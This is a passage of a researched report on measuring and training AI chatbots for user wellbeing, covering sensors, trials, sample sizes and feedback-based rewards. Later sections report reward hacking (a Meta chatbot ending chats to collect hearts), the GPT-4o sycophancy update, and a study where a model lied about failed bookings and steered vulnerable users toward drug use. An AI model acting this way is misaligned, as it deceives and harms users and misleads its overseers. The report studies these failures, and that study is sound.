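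SensorFM can't show whether a model can track changes within a person, because Narayanswamy and colleagues averaged each person's data over all their days and used a single label per person. They caution that predicting differences across a population is not the same as forecasting changes in an individual. *PULSE* (2026) likewise recommends testing models separately on new populations, within one population, and after adapting them to each person. The company would most need the last of these tests, and the model would have to predict changes in a person's answers more accurately than a baseline that assumes no change.

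### Why the models predict depression rather than life satisfaction

Depression suits this method because some of its symptoms are changes in sleep, energy and activity, which devices can detect. Researchers can also label the data with short, established questionnaires, and doctors can use early warnings. Life satisfaction and meaning have no comparable physical signs. A watch may record much the same data for a night spent nursing a sick child as for a night of insomnia, though the first may feel far more worthwhile.

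SensorFM's eight mental-health tasks cover depression, anxiety, stress, diagnoses and medication. GLOBEM's surveys also asked about positive and negative feelings, but its benchmark covers only depression. Wang and colleagues included a questionnaire on flourishing, which covers purpose, relationships and optimism. They found that its scores had only a few correlations with the sensor data, none above 0.36, but correlated at 0.47 with the students' own reports of positive mood.

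People can also have few symptoms of depression without doing well. Like the yes/no questions behind the $75,000 plateau, depression scales can't distinguish someone who is mildly bored from someone having the best year of their life. A model trained on them might detect that an update was making some users miserable, but it would have little information for detecting improvements in everyone else's lives.

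### How using an AI assistant changes the features

Even a model that tracked mood well could give the wrong answer about an AI system, because using the system changes the behaviour from which the model infers mood. Consider an invented user whose answers give her a symptom score of 6 at the start, and the same score after a month with either of two versions of the chatbot. A simple model adds or subtracts points for three features:

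| Feature | Points per unit | Before | With text version | With voice version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen time (hours a day) | +0.5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Steps (thousands a day) | −0.4 | 6 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Messages to other people (per day) | −0.05 | 20 | 14 | 18 |
| Predicted symptom score | | 6.0 | 7.0 | 5.2 |

The text version adds an hour of screen time because she types to it. It also orders her groceries, which saves her a walk, and helps her arrange dinner with a friend in one message instead of seven. With the voice version, she looks at the screen less and carries her phone around the house, so the phone counts steps it used to miss. The model rates the voice version 1.8 points better, although she feels the same with both.

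Some of these changes could matter. Sending fewer messages might be the first sign that she is losing touch with friends. But the count is the same whether she talks to the chatbot instead of her friends or only uses it to save some typing.

Random assignment doesn't remove this error, just as it doesn't remove response shift. To check for it, the company could survey a random sample of users of each version and compare the model's average error in the two groups. If the errors differ, the company can subtract the difference, but the precision of the result then depends mostly on the number of survey answers. Even with sensor data from every user, predictions that correlate with the answers at 0.45 would reduce the number of answers needed by only about a fifth (0.45² ≈ 0.20).

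The pandemic is the nearest real comparison to AI assistants changing people's behaviour. In GLOBEM, students' daily steps fell by nearly half in 2020 and 2021, while the share of weekly reports indicating at least mild symptoms stayed close to 47% across the four years. A model that treated low step counts as a sign of depression would have predicted a large rise in symptoms. Xu and colleagues trained algorithms on the years before the pandemic and tested them on the years after it began, then did the reverse, and the best algorithm averaged 0.53. Lockdown can't fully explain this result, since the algorithms also did poorly on other unseen years. AI assistants probably change behaviour less abruptly than lockdown did, but a company comparing two versions of an assistant would be looking for much smaller effects.

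### Better numbers without better lives

Wang and colleagues gave students no feedback from the app, to avoid influencing the behaviour they were measuring. Training an assistant to improve a sensor-based score would reward it for influencing that behaviour.

The easiest way for an assistant to improve a predicted symptom score is to exploit errors in the features used to predict it. If software infers sleep from a dark room and a still, locked phone, a chatbot that says goodnight at eleven and stops replying will add an hour of recorded sleep for a user who lies awake. The assistant could also change behaviour that the device measures correctly. Reminders to walk may raise someone's step count by 2,000 a day and so lower the predicted symptom score, whether or not the person feels better. Walking and sleeping more are often good for people, so a company shouldn't assume such a gain is false.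 But the model was trained on data from people who chose how much to walk, and its predictions may not hold for people who walk because an app keeps reminding them.

The scores also leave out everyone without a suitable device. Narayanswamy and colleagues note that Fitbit and Pixel Watch users may not represent the wider population and include a larger share of women. Suppose 30% of the chatbot's users wear a watch. If an update raises their wellbeing by 0.1 points and lowers everyone else's by 0.1, even accurate watch data would show a gain of 0.1, although the average across all users has fallen by 0.04.

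Missing data from people who do have devices is also unlikely to be random. If unhappy users stop charging their watches, the measured average will improve. *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions*, a review, describes a study of schizophrenia in which the completeness of the sensor data was associated with patients' later symptoms. In StudentLife, the researchers removed data when they detected that a student had left the phone in a dorm during the day, but a day spent in bed without touching the phone could look the same.

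Response shift, a change in the standards people use to rate their own lives, is less of a problem for passive sensing than for surveys. A fixed model estimates wellbeing from phone and wearable data without using new questionnaire answers, so a chatbot can't raise its score by persuading users to expect less from life. The advantage disappears if the company retrains the model on new answers, which it would have to do as people's behaviour changed.

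The largest losses may be in things that devices don't measure. A late dinner with old friends lowers a sleep score, and so does having a baby. An AI assistant rewarded when users sleep well and keep regular habits could gradually steer them away from things that make their lives worth living, while the data showed their health improving.

### Consent and the EU's ban on inferring emotions

StudentLife's lead researcher, Andrew Campbell, said the app raised major privacy concerns (Dartmouth, 2014). The researchers explained to each student what the phone would collect before the student signed a consent form, and they deleted the data of anyone who left. The microphone also picked up the voices of people nearby, who had not signed a consent form. A company with millions of users would find it hard even to explain the data collection to each user individually, and asking them to tick a box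 during installation is a poor substitute.

People can be identified from this data even after their names are removed. Xu and colleagues gave a simple model 50 days of features from each participant, then used it to match further days to one of 705 yearly records. It picked the right record 46% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

Under the EU's AI Act, companies may not use AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data in workplaces or educational institutions, even if the employee or student consents, except for medical or safety purposes. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 (Marassi, 2025, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Act classifies emotion recognition systems outside the ban as high-risk. This would include a system that inferred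 ordinary consumers' emotions from their watches.

The European Commission has published guidelines on the ban's scope, though Marassi notes that they aren't binding. They exclude physical states such as fatigue and pain from the ban, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 25*. An employer could therefore use watch data to estimate how tired its staff are, but not how happy they are. The guidelines also exclude emotions inferred from written text, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. But the ban does apply to emotions inferred from the way someone types, as HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* lists keystrokes among the data it covers.

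If the company sells its chatbot to European employers, the ban stops it from using workers' heart rates to check whether an update has made them happier. The company can still score the messages workers write to the chatbot, subject to data-protection law, but those messages are the signal the chatbot can most easily influence.

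## Measuring the effect of an AI system on wellbeing

Suppose the chatbot company has a wellbeing measure it can trust. It still can't learn what the chatbot does to people by comparing heavy users with light users, because the two groups might differ even if the chatbot had never existed. These are invented life-satisfaction averages for 200 users, half of whom were lonely when they signed up:

| | Light users | Heavy users |
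|---|---|---|
| Lonely at sign-up | 4.0 (40 people) | 4.6 (60 people) |
| Not lonely at sign-up | 7.0 (60 people) | 7.6 (40 people) |
| Everyone | 5.8 | 5.8 |

In this example, heavy use raises everyone's satisfaction by 0.6 points. Heavy and light users still have the same average, because more of the heavy users were lonely to begin with. Loneliness confounds the comparison because it affects both how much people use the product and how satisfied they are. With other numbers, confounding could hide a harm or make a useless product look good.

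A company that knew who had been lonely could compare people within each row. But it would also need data on their income, health, recent divorces and anything else that matters, from before the chatbot could have affected them. Randomisation removes the need for this data because it balances all these factors, including those nobody thought to measure. If a coin toss decided who became a heavy user, about half of each group would be lonely, the averages would be about 5.5 and 6.1, and the difference would be the true 0.6.

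### Anthropic's survey of Claude users

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) illustrates how much a survey without random assignment leaves unanswered. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026, surveyed 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to its usage records. It scored their life satisfaction, their relationships, how capable they felt, and how well they knew their own minds.

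*Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that time spent on Claude.ai, days of use and number of conversations were almost unrelated to any of the four scores. The sample was large enough that chance would rarely produce a correlation beyond about ±0.04, so a strong relationship would probably have shown up. But a benefit can exist without a correlation, as in the invented table. The usage records also cover only Claude, so someone who spends three hours a day on ChatGPT could count as a light user.

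How people used AI was more closely related to their wellbeing. Anthropic scored each person on intentional use, which means using AI by choice rather than out of habit and feeling in control of it. This score correlated at 0.36 with self-knowledge, 0.29 with relationships, 0.21 with capability and 0.17 with life satisfaction. It therefore shares 13% of its variation with self-knowledge (the square of 0.36) and 3% with life satisfaction. The two weakest correlations shrank when Anthropic adjusted for people who rate everything highly, according to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. The strongest correlation may partly reflect similar questions, since someone who says they know their own mind will probably also say they chose to use AI deliberately.

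Anthropic suggests that people who know what they want may find it easier to decide when to use AI, and that people who feel cut off from others may open a chatbot without thinking when they could have asked a friend. In both cases, the correlation would exist because wellbeing affects AI use, not the reverse. If a company assumed the reverse and added reminders to use its chatbot intentionally, the reminders might not improve wellbeing.

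Capability was the only one of the four scores to change significantly over the six months, falling from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. Among people aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27. The largest drop was in people's agreement that they were building new skills and knowledge, so they may have felt they were improving more slowly rather than getting worse.

凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026) argues that AI isn't to blame for users feeling less capable, because people whose Claude use increased came to feel slightly more capable. But people who are gaining confidence may take on more projects and use Claude for them, so this doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic had no comparison group of non-users, so it can't tell whether other people's confidence also fell. Many young people start a course or a job in September, which could make them feel less capable whether or not they use Claude.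 Anthropic also didn't test anyone's skills.

Only 28% of the first group answered the second survey, and Anthropic wrote its own questions. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, told Al Jazeera that it would have been "fairly easy to employ psychometrically validated measures", Faisal reports. Allem also questioned whether the results apply to other people. That doubt seems justified. The participants were active, paying users, according to 凤凰网, so the sample may well have missed people who cancelled because Claude had made them miserable. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, noted the conflict of interest in a company studying its own product, but said the findings matched his own observations. Anthropic did publish an unwelcome result about capability, which is mildly reassuring about its honesty but doesn't strengthen the study's design.

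Surveys of other products have had different results. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more socially engaged with chatbots at the second survey had lower wellbeing, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. But Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in that same survey, so they can't tell which changed first. Engagement in the first survey had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later. The two companies' products may affect people differently or just attract different people.

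### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. All of them had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84% used it most often for productivity. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. These are the differences between the two groups, adjusted for how people were doing beforehand:

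| Outcome | 14-day group minus 1-day group (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | 0.58 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | 0.02 |

The evidence that people saw others more often is stronger than the evidence that they spent more time socialising. The average increase in time wasn't statistically significant, although the gap between the groups grew over the fortnight. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on people's emotional state or broader wellbeing.

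When people in the 14-day group were asked how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of responses described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked an AI for, such as a recipe. Another 42% described little or no change. In Anthropic's interviews about relationships, 7% of people said they now turned to AI instead of asking others for help. Few people seem to notice this kind of displacement, but a trial can detect it even when they don't.

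The trial estimates the effect of stopping only for established users who were willing to stop for $40 a week. People who can't do their jobs without AI would probably have refused. The company also can't learn from the trial which version of its chatbot is better for users.

An AI product designed to improve wellbeing may reduce loneliness. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app for students, in which loneliness fell faster among students who had the app than among those who didn't. Loneliness also fell in the control group over the semester, so a before-and-after comparison would have overstated the app's effect.

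### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose. By the end, people were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

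People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. But they chose how long to talk, so, as with a survey, this result doesn't establish that talking longer caused these differences. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start of the study, but that doesn't account for later events, such as a breakup in the second week that leads someone to talk to ChatGPT every night.

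Fang and colleagues also report that voice users were less lonely than text users after adjusting for daily use. That adjustment can undo the benefit of randomisation, because voice made people talk for longer. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, while people with text averaged 4.4. Comparing people who all talked for six minutes therefore means comparing typical voice users with text users who talked for unusually long, perhaps because they were lonely.

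### Following advice without lasting benefit

People often say they follow a chatbot's advice. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in a study by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) reported doing so on matters such as health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations with an AI. Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting benefit to the participants' wellbeing.

People's reports may exaggerate how much advice influences them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a real donation decision after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the groups. This shows that a company can't judge an adviser's effect from how convincing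 users find it. It doesn't show that people ignore personal advice, because a decision about a donation is very different from one about a career.

The timing of the measurement also matters. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people rated their happiness straight after talking to a chatbot or writing in a journal about the same topics, and the ratings were higher after the chatbot conversations. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a similar initial increase brought no detectable lasting benefit.

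### Comparison with Facebook and Instagram

Researchers have run larger deactivation trials with social media. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2026), recruited about 35,000 users before the 2020 US election. Some stopped using one of the platforms for six weeks, and others for only the first week. Compared with stopping for one week, stopping for six improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 SD for Facebook and 0.04 SD for Instagram. In an earlier trial by Allcott and colleagues, leaving Facebook for four weeks in 2018 improved wellbeing by about 0.09 SD.

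Zhao and colleagues had far fewer participants, so the results don't establish that giving up social media improves people's mood while giving up AI doesn't. Two weeks after their trial, people in the 14-day group were in a better emotional state by an estimated 0.08 SD, which is more than either of the 2020 effects. The p-value of 0.29 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.22, so AI could have a larger effect than Facebook on how people feel, or none.

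### How many people a trial needs

The required sample size depends mainly on the size of the effect. If each group has n people, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2/n) SD. It counts as statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true effect d has to be a further 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in total. Solving d = 2.8 × √(2/n) gives

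n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16/d²

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people needed.

Measuring everyone before the trial reduces the required sample, because much of the variation in final scores was already there at the start. If scores before and after correlate at r, adjusting for the first score multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². For a single life-satisfaction question, r might be about 0.6, the typical reliability of one question. In Fang and colleagues' trial, each extra point of loneliness at the start predicted 0.88 extra points at the end, which is roughly the correlation if the spread of scores stayed the same.

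| Effect (SD) | People per group, no baseline | With a baseline, r = 0.6 | With a baseline, r = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 180 | 110 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 1,000 | 360 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 4,100 | 1,400 |
| 0.01 | 160,000 | 102,000 | 36,000 |

These sample sizes count only participants who finish the trial, so if a fifth drop out, the trial has to start with 25% more people. Adjusting for each person's first score gives a more precise estimate than subtracting it from their last score. When the correlation between the two scores (r) is below 0.5, subtracting makes the estimate noisier than ignoring the first score.

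Zhao and colleagues planned to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD, and 500 people finished the trial, about 250 per group. With r at 0.88, a trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 SD, which is slightly more than the 0.10 SD they found for loneliness. As with StudentLife's correlations, a significant result from a trial this small is likely to be an overestimate, so the true effect may be smaller than 0.10 SD.

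Fang and colleagues report that people using the engaging voice were 0.03 less lonely than people using text, but the units need checking before any such comparison. Their loneliness scale runs from 1 to 4 and has an SD of 0.77. If the 0.03 is in points on that scale, the effect is about 0.04 SD, and detecting it reliably would take more than 2,000 people per group even with a good baseline. The trial had about 327 people for each of the three modes. Its reported p-value of 0.02 implies a standard error of about 0.013 points, but the calculation above gives about 0.029. The mismatch is worse if the 0.03 is already in SDs. The calculation is rough, but the standard errors differ enough to make the reported differences between voice and text doubtful.

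### Why 0.01 SD can matter

No individual user would notice a change of 0.01 SD, which is about 0.02 points on a 0–10 scale with an SD of 2. Across a billion users, that is 20 million points. Unemployed people in Deaton's Gallup data were about 0.8 points below people with full-time jobs, so the total would equal the gap associated with 25 million people being out of work. This sum treats many tiny losses as equivalent to fewer large ones, which some people would dispute. But an average loss of 0.01 SD might also consist of large losses, for example if 1% of users each lost a full SD and nobody else was affected.

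A company with several hundred million users can recruit 160,000 people per group. If a tenth of users answer its survey, it needs to give each version to 1.6 million people. But a sample that large can't correct for a composition effect. Suppose one version drives away an extra 1% of its users, whose wellbeing is 1 SD below average. The average among those who remain rises by 0.01 SD, as large as the effect the company is looking for. To avoid this error, the company has to survey everyone it assigned to each version, including people who have quit.

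### Dropout and knowing one's group

In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 14% of the 14-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group. The difference in payment probably contributed, since people who completed the 14 days without AI received an $80 bonus and people who completed one day received $5.71. Uneven dropout can create a false effect if the people who leave one group were doing unusually well or badly. But it could explain the whole difference in loneliness only if the extra people who left the one-day group had improved by about 0.7 SD more than those who stayed. That seems unlikely, though it could explain part of the difference.

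Among people who finished, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group fully followed the instructions. Zhao and colleagues kept everyone in their assigned group, which preserves the benefit of randomisation but probably makes the estimated effect smaller than the effect of actually stopping. Removing people who broke the rules would have left one group more disciplined than the other.

People in such a trial also know whether they have given up AI. Someone who believes that chatbots isolate people may expect to feel less lonely without one, and report that they do. The comparison group gave up AI for one day to reduce this problem, but participants still knew whether they had given it up for one day or 14. Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group reported spending 0.43 SD less time on AI than the comparison group, but the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no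 significant difference in messages, sessions or time. This discrepancy is a reason to be cautious about the other self-reports, although the records are too noisy and incomplete to prove that people misreported their use. A company comparing two versions of a chatbot has less of this problem, because it doesn't have to tell users which version they have.

### Effects on people who don't use the system

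A chatbot can affect people other than its users. For example, when someone asks it for a recipe instead of phoning her father, he doesn't get to talk to her. Zhao and colleagues didn't survey participants' families and friends, who may have enjoyed the extra contact or been annoyed by the questions.

An ordinary randomised trial can miss a chatbot's effects on people other than the user, even when they are larger than its effect on the user. Suppose that using a chatbot raises a person's wellbeing by 0.05 SD, but that her wellbeing also falls in proportion to the share of her friends who use it, by 0.08 SD if they all do. A company gives the chatbot to a random half of a city, so about half of each person's friends use it. Non-users lose 0.04 SD, while users gain 0.05 SD and lose 0.04 SD, a net gain of 0.01 SD. Comparing the two groups would correctly show that users are 0.05 SD better off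 than non-users. Yet if everyone in the city used the chatbot, they would all be 0.03 SD worse off than if nobody did.

To detect this, the company could randomise whole towns, schools or workplaces and survey everyone in them, whether or not they use the chatbot. This requires more people than randomising individuals because colleagues, for example, tend to be alike. If m people answer in each workplace and a share ρ of the variation lies between workplaces, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 people per workplace and ρ at 0.02, it almost doubles. The chatbot would still affect users' friends in other towns, so the estimate would be imperfect.

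Such effects can also lead people to use a product that they wish didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this with American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). On average, TikTok users wanted about $59 to deactivate their accounts while other students stayed on, but would pay about $28 to have everyone, including themselves, taken off it. Part of the $59 is compensation for being left out, though the figure would usually be read as evidence that TikTok benefits its users.

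It isn't known how far this applies to chatbots, which don't depend on friends having accounts in the same way. But a student may use one to write essays because her classmates do, and a job applicant may use one because employers now expect polished letters. 虎嗅网 reports that a programmer Anthropic interviewed missed writing code by hand but felt there was no way back. Taking Claude away from that programmer alone might make the job harder and lower their wellbeing, even if they would rather nobody in the profession had it.

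## Training AI systems on signals of user wellbeing

A randomised trial compares whole versions of a chatbot, but training has to reward or discourage individual replies, often millions of them. No company can ask users how their lives are going after every message. It can instead survey a small sample of users, train a reward model to predict their answers from what they did in the product, and train the system to raise the prediction. Technology companies already do this with signals of satisfaction and approval, the closest existing cases to training on wellbeing.

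### Turning a few answers into a reward

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, trains its recommendations partly on survey answers. The app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and people respond less than 2% of the time, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. Part of the ranking model learns from these answers to predict which of two videos a user would find more satisfying. These predictions adjust the main ranking, which otherwise learns from behaviour such as likes and watch time. In a seven-day randomised test in two parts of the app, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%. Watch time also rose by about 0.5%, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of sustained value to users, though a week is too short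 to establish that.

Errors begin when the company collects the answers. The question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so the sample leaves out people who swiped away at once. Being satisfied with a video is also very different from being satisfied with life. To validate the question, Li and colleagues showed that the answers agree with users' behaviour, but they had used a survey because they considered behaviour a poor guide to satisfaction.

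Predicting the missing answers adds more error. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual survey answers at about 0.2, which means the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in the answers. Researchers are now also trying to predict people's satisfaction with AI-written search summaries from interaction logs, as in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026).

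Even a predictor that passes a demanding test can go wrong once a company trains on it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta used Love reactions, heart emojis that users can attach to the chatbot's replies. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly for Love reactions, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in reactions. Han and colleagues then trained two new versions with different weights on the prediction, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety:

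| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. So the trained versions learned to end conversations. They asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. The high correlation did not reveal this problem, because nothing had pushed the earlier versions to say goodbye more often.

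Real Love reactions rose, so the predictor wasn't simply wrong. The chatbot also became more cheerful, which some users may have enjoyed. But reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a pleasant reply is an especially weak sign that a user's life is improving.

### Crediting one reply with a later outcome

Suppose the chatbot company asks about life satisfaction on the first and last day of a month. Random error has an SD of about 1.3 points in one answer, and so about 1.8 in the change between two answers. If one unusually good reply raises satisfaction by 0.01 points, detecting its effect would take about 520,000 users per group, using the earlier sample-size formula (16/(0.01/1.8)²). Each user may also have read hundreds of other replies that month, changed jobs or caught flu. Random assignment balances these influences between two versions, but the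 company would have to repeat the experiment for every kind of reply it wanted to reward.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describe three ways to obtain a more usable signal:

- The cheapest is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider someone else's perspective. Researchers would still have to check that the behaviour leads to better outcomes.
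- A more expensive option is to train a model to predict how a conversation will turn out and reward each reply for improving the prediction.
- The most expensive is to compare whole conversations by what users report later, such as how much they regret a decision.

With the second option, errors in the intermediate predictions cancel out if the company eventually learns the real outcome. Suppose the model first predicts that a user will rate her life 6.0 next month, then revises this to 6.2, 5.9 and 6.4 after three replies. The replies receive rewards of +0.2, −0.3 and +0.5. If she then answers 5, the company deducts 1.4, the gap between the last prediction and her answer. The conversation's total reward is then −1.0, which is her answer minus the first prediction. If she never answers, the company can't make that deduction, and the total stays at +0.4. The method also can't correct a bad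 survey question, because it only divides credit among the replies for whatever outcome the company has chosen.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

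OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives a fuller account. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and describes no experiment that removed only the ratings reward, so we can't tell how much of the problem the ratings caused.

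OpenAI's checks before release failed to catch the problem. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the users' response. That response included thumbs ratings, so OpenAI was partly testing the model on the same kind of signal it had trained the model to raise. A measure not used in training might have revealed the problem.

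By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests look good.

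### Manipulating the users who reward it

Training on user feedback can produce worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), researchers trained a small Llama 3 model on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model replied to the users, another model rated the replies on their behalf, and the researchers trained the first model to produce more replies like the highly rated ones. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a flight-booking tool returned an error that the user didn't see, the model learned to say that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip.

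Williams and colleagues also tested what happens when only a few users reward bad advice. In a therapy-like setting, they made 2% of users gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and hinted at this in each user's background. The model learned to encourage those users in harmful habits, such as drug use, while giving the other 98% sensible advice. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

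These users were simulated, and the hints made the vulnerable ones easier to identify than real vulnerable users might be. Still, a chatbot with memory may have much more information about its users than a few lines of background. Harm to such a small group would also be easy to miss in an average across all users.

### Advice that people prefer

Real people also reward flattery. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in a *Science* study that people preferred sycophantic advice even though it made them less willing to behave well towards others. According to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google, 2026), participants felt less responsible for a conflict and were less willing to repair the relationship. Anderson and colleagues add that sycophantic models made people more dependent on the system. The *Science* study measured intentions, so it doesn't establish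 that anyone went on to treat a friend or partner worse.

Denton and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. If that result holds up, flattery could make a chatbot more attractive partly by making interactions with people less so, and this would register as success in a survey about the chatbot.

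These studies examine how sycophancy affects people, not how often the newest models are sycophantic. Developers seem able to reduce sycophancy, since Anthropic reports that its rate in relationship guidance halved between two recent versions of Claude. But Denton and colleagues argue that the underlying cause remains, because developers still rely heavily on people's immediate judgements of single replies.

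### What recommender platforms learned from surveys

Social media companies faced this problem earlier, when they ranked posts by how likely people were to click on them. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they later say they don't like them. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, compares a platform that ranks posts this way to a host who refills a guest's bowl of crisps whenever it is empty, even though the guest may be trying to eat less.

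Many platforms now survey users about particular posts and use the answers to predict what other users would say. Moehring and colleagues cite research in which combining surveys with behaviour increased users' reported satisfaction. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook found a 12% drop in views of misinformation in a 15-day test when it added a predicted "worth your time" answer to its ranking of political posts. The two reports aren't fully independent, since four people worked on both, and some of the workshop's evidence comes from platforms that haven't published their data.

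Workshop participants said that people tend to answer five-point questions with a four or five, which makes it hard to tell a good post from a very good one. YouTube responded with a scale worded to run from "not good" through "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Surveys helped platforms choose better posts, but there is little evidence that they improved people's lives. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking usually move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. A Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in wellbeing between users who got a major ranking change and users who went without it for six months. Platforms had more success with narrow aims, such as reducing unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers. That may be encouraging for a chatbot company that wants to fix a specific harm, but the small effects on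 broad measures suggest that a reward for general wellbeing would be mostly noise.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) accepts predicted survey answers as a reasonable substitute when users haven't told a platform directly what they want. It also recommends outside surveys of how many users regret their time on the platform. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to keep some users on the old design for at least 12 months, so slower effects have time to appear.

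### When an early signal can replace a later one

A company that can't wait 12 months needs a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for a later one. For example, mood after a week can stand in for life satisfaction after a year only if the update affects later satisfaction entirely through that early mood. Among people with the same early mood, later satisfaction then wouldn't depend on which version they used. The statistician Ross Prentice set out this condition in 1989, and a correlation between the two measurements isn't enough to meet it.

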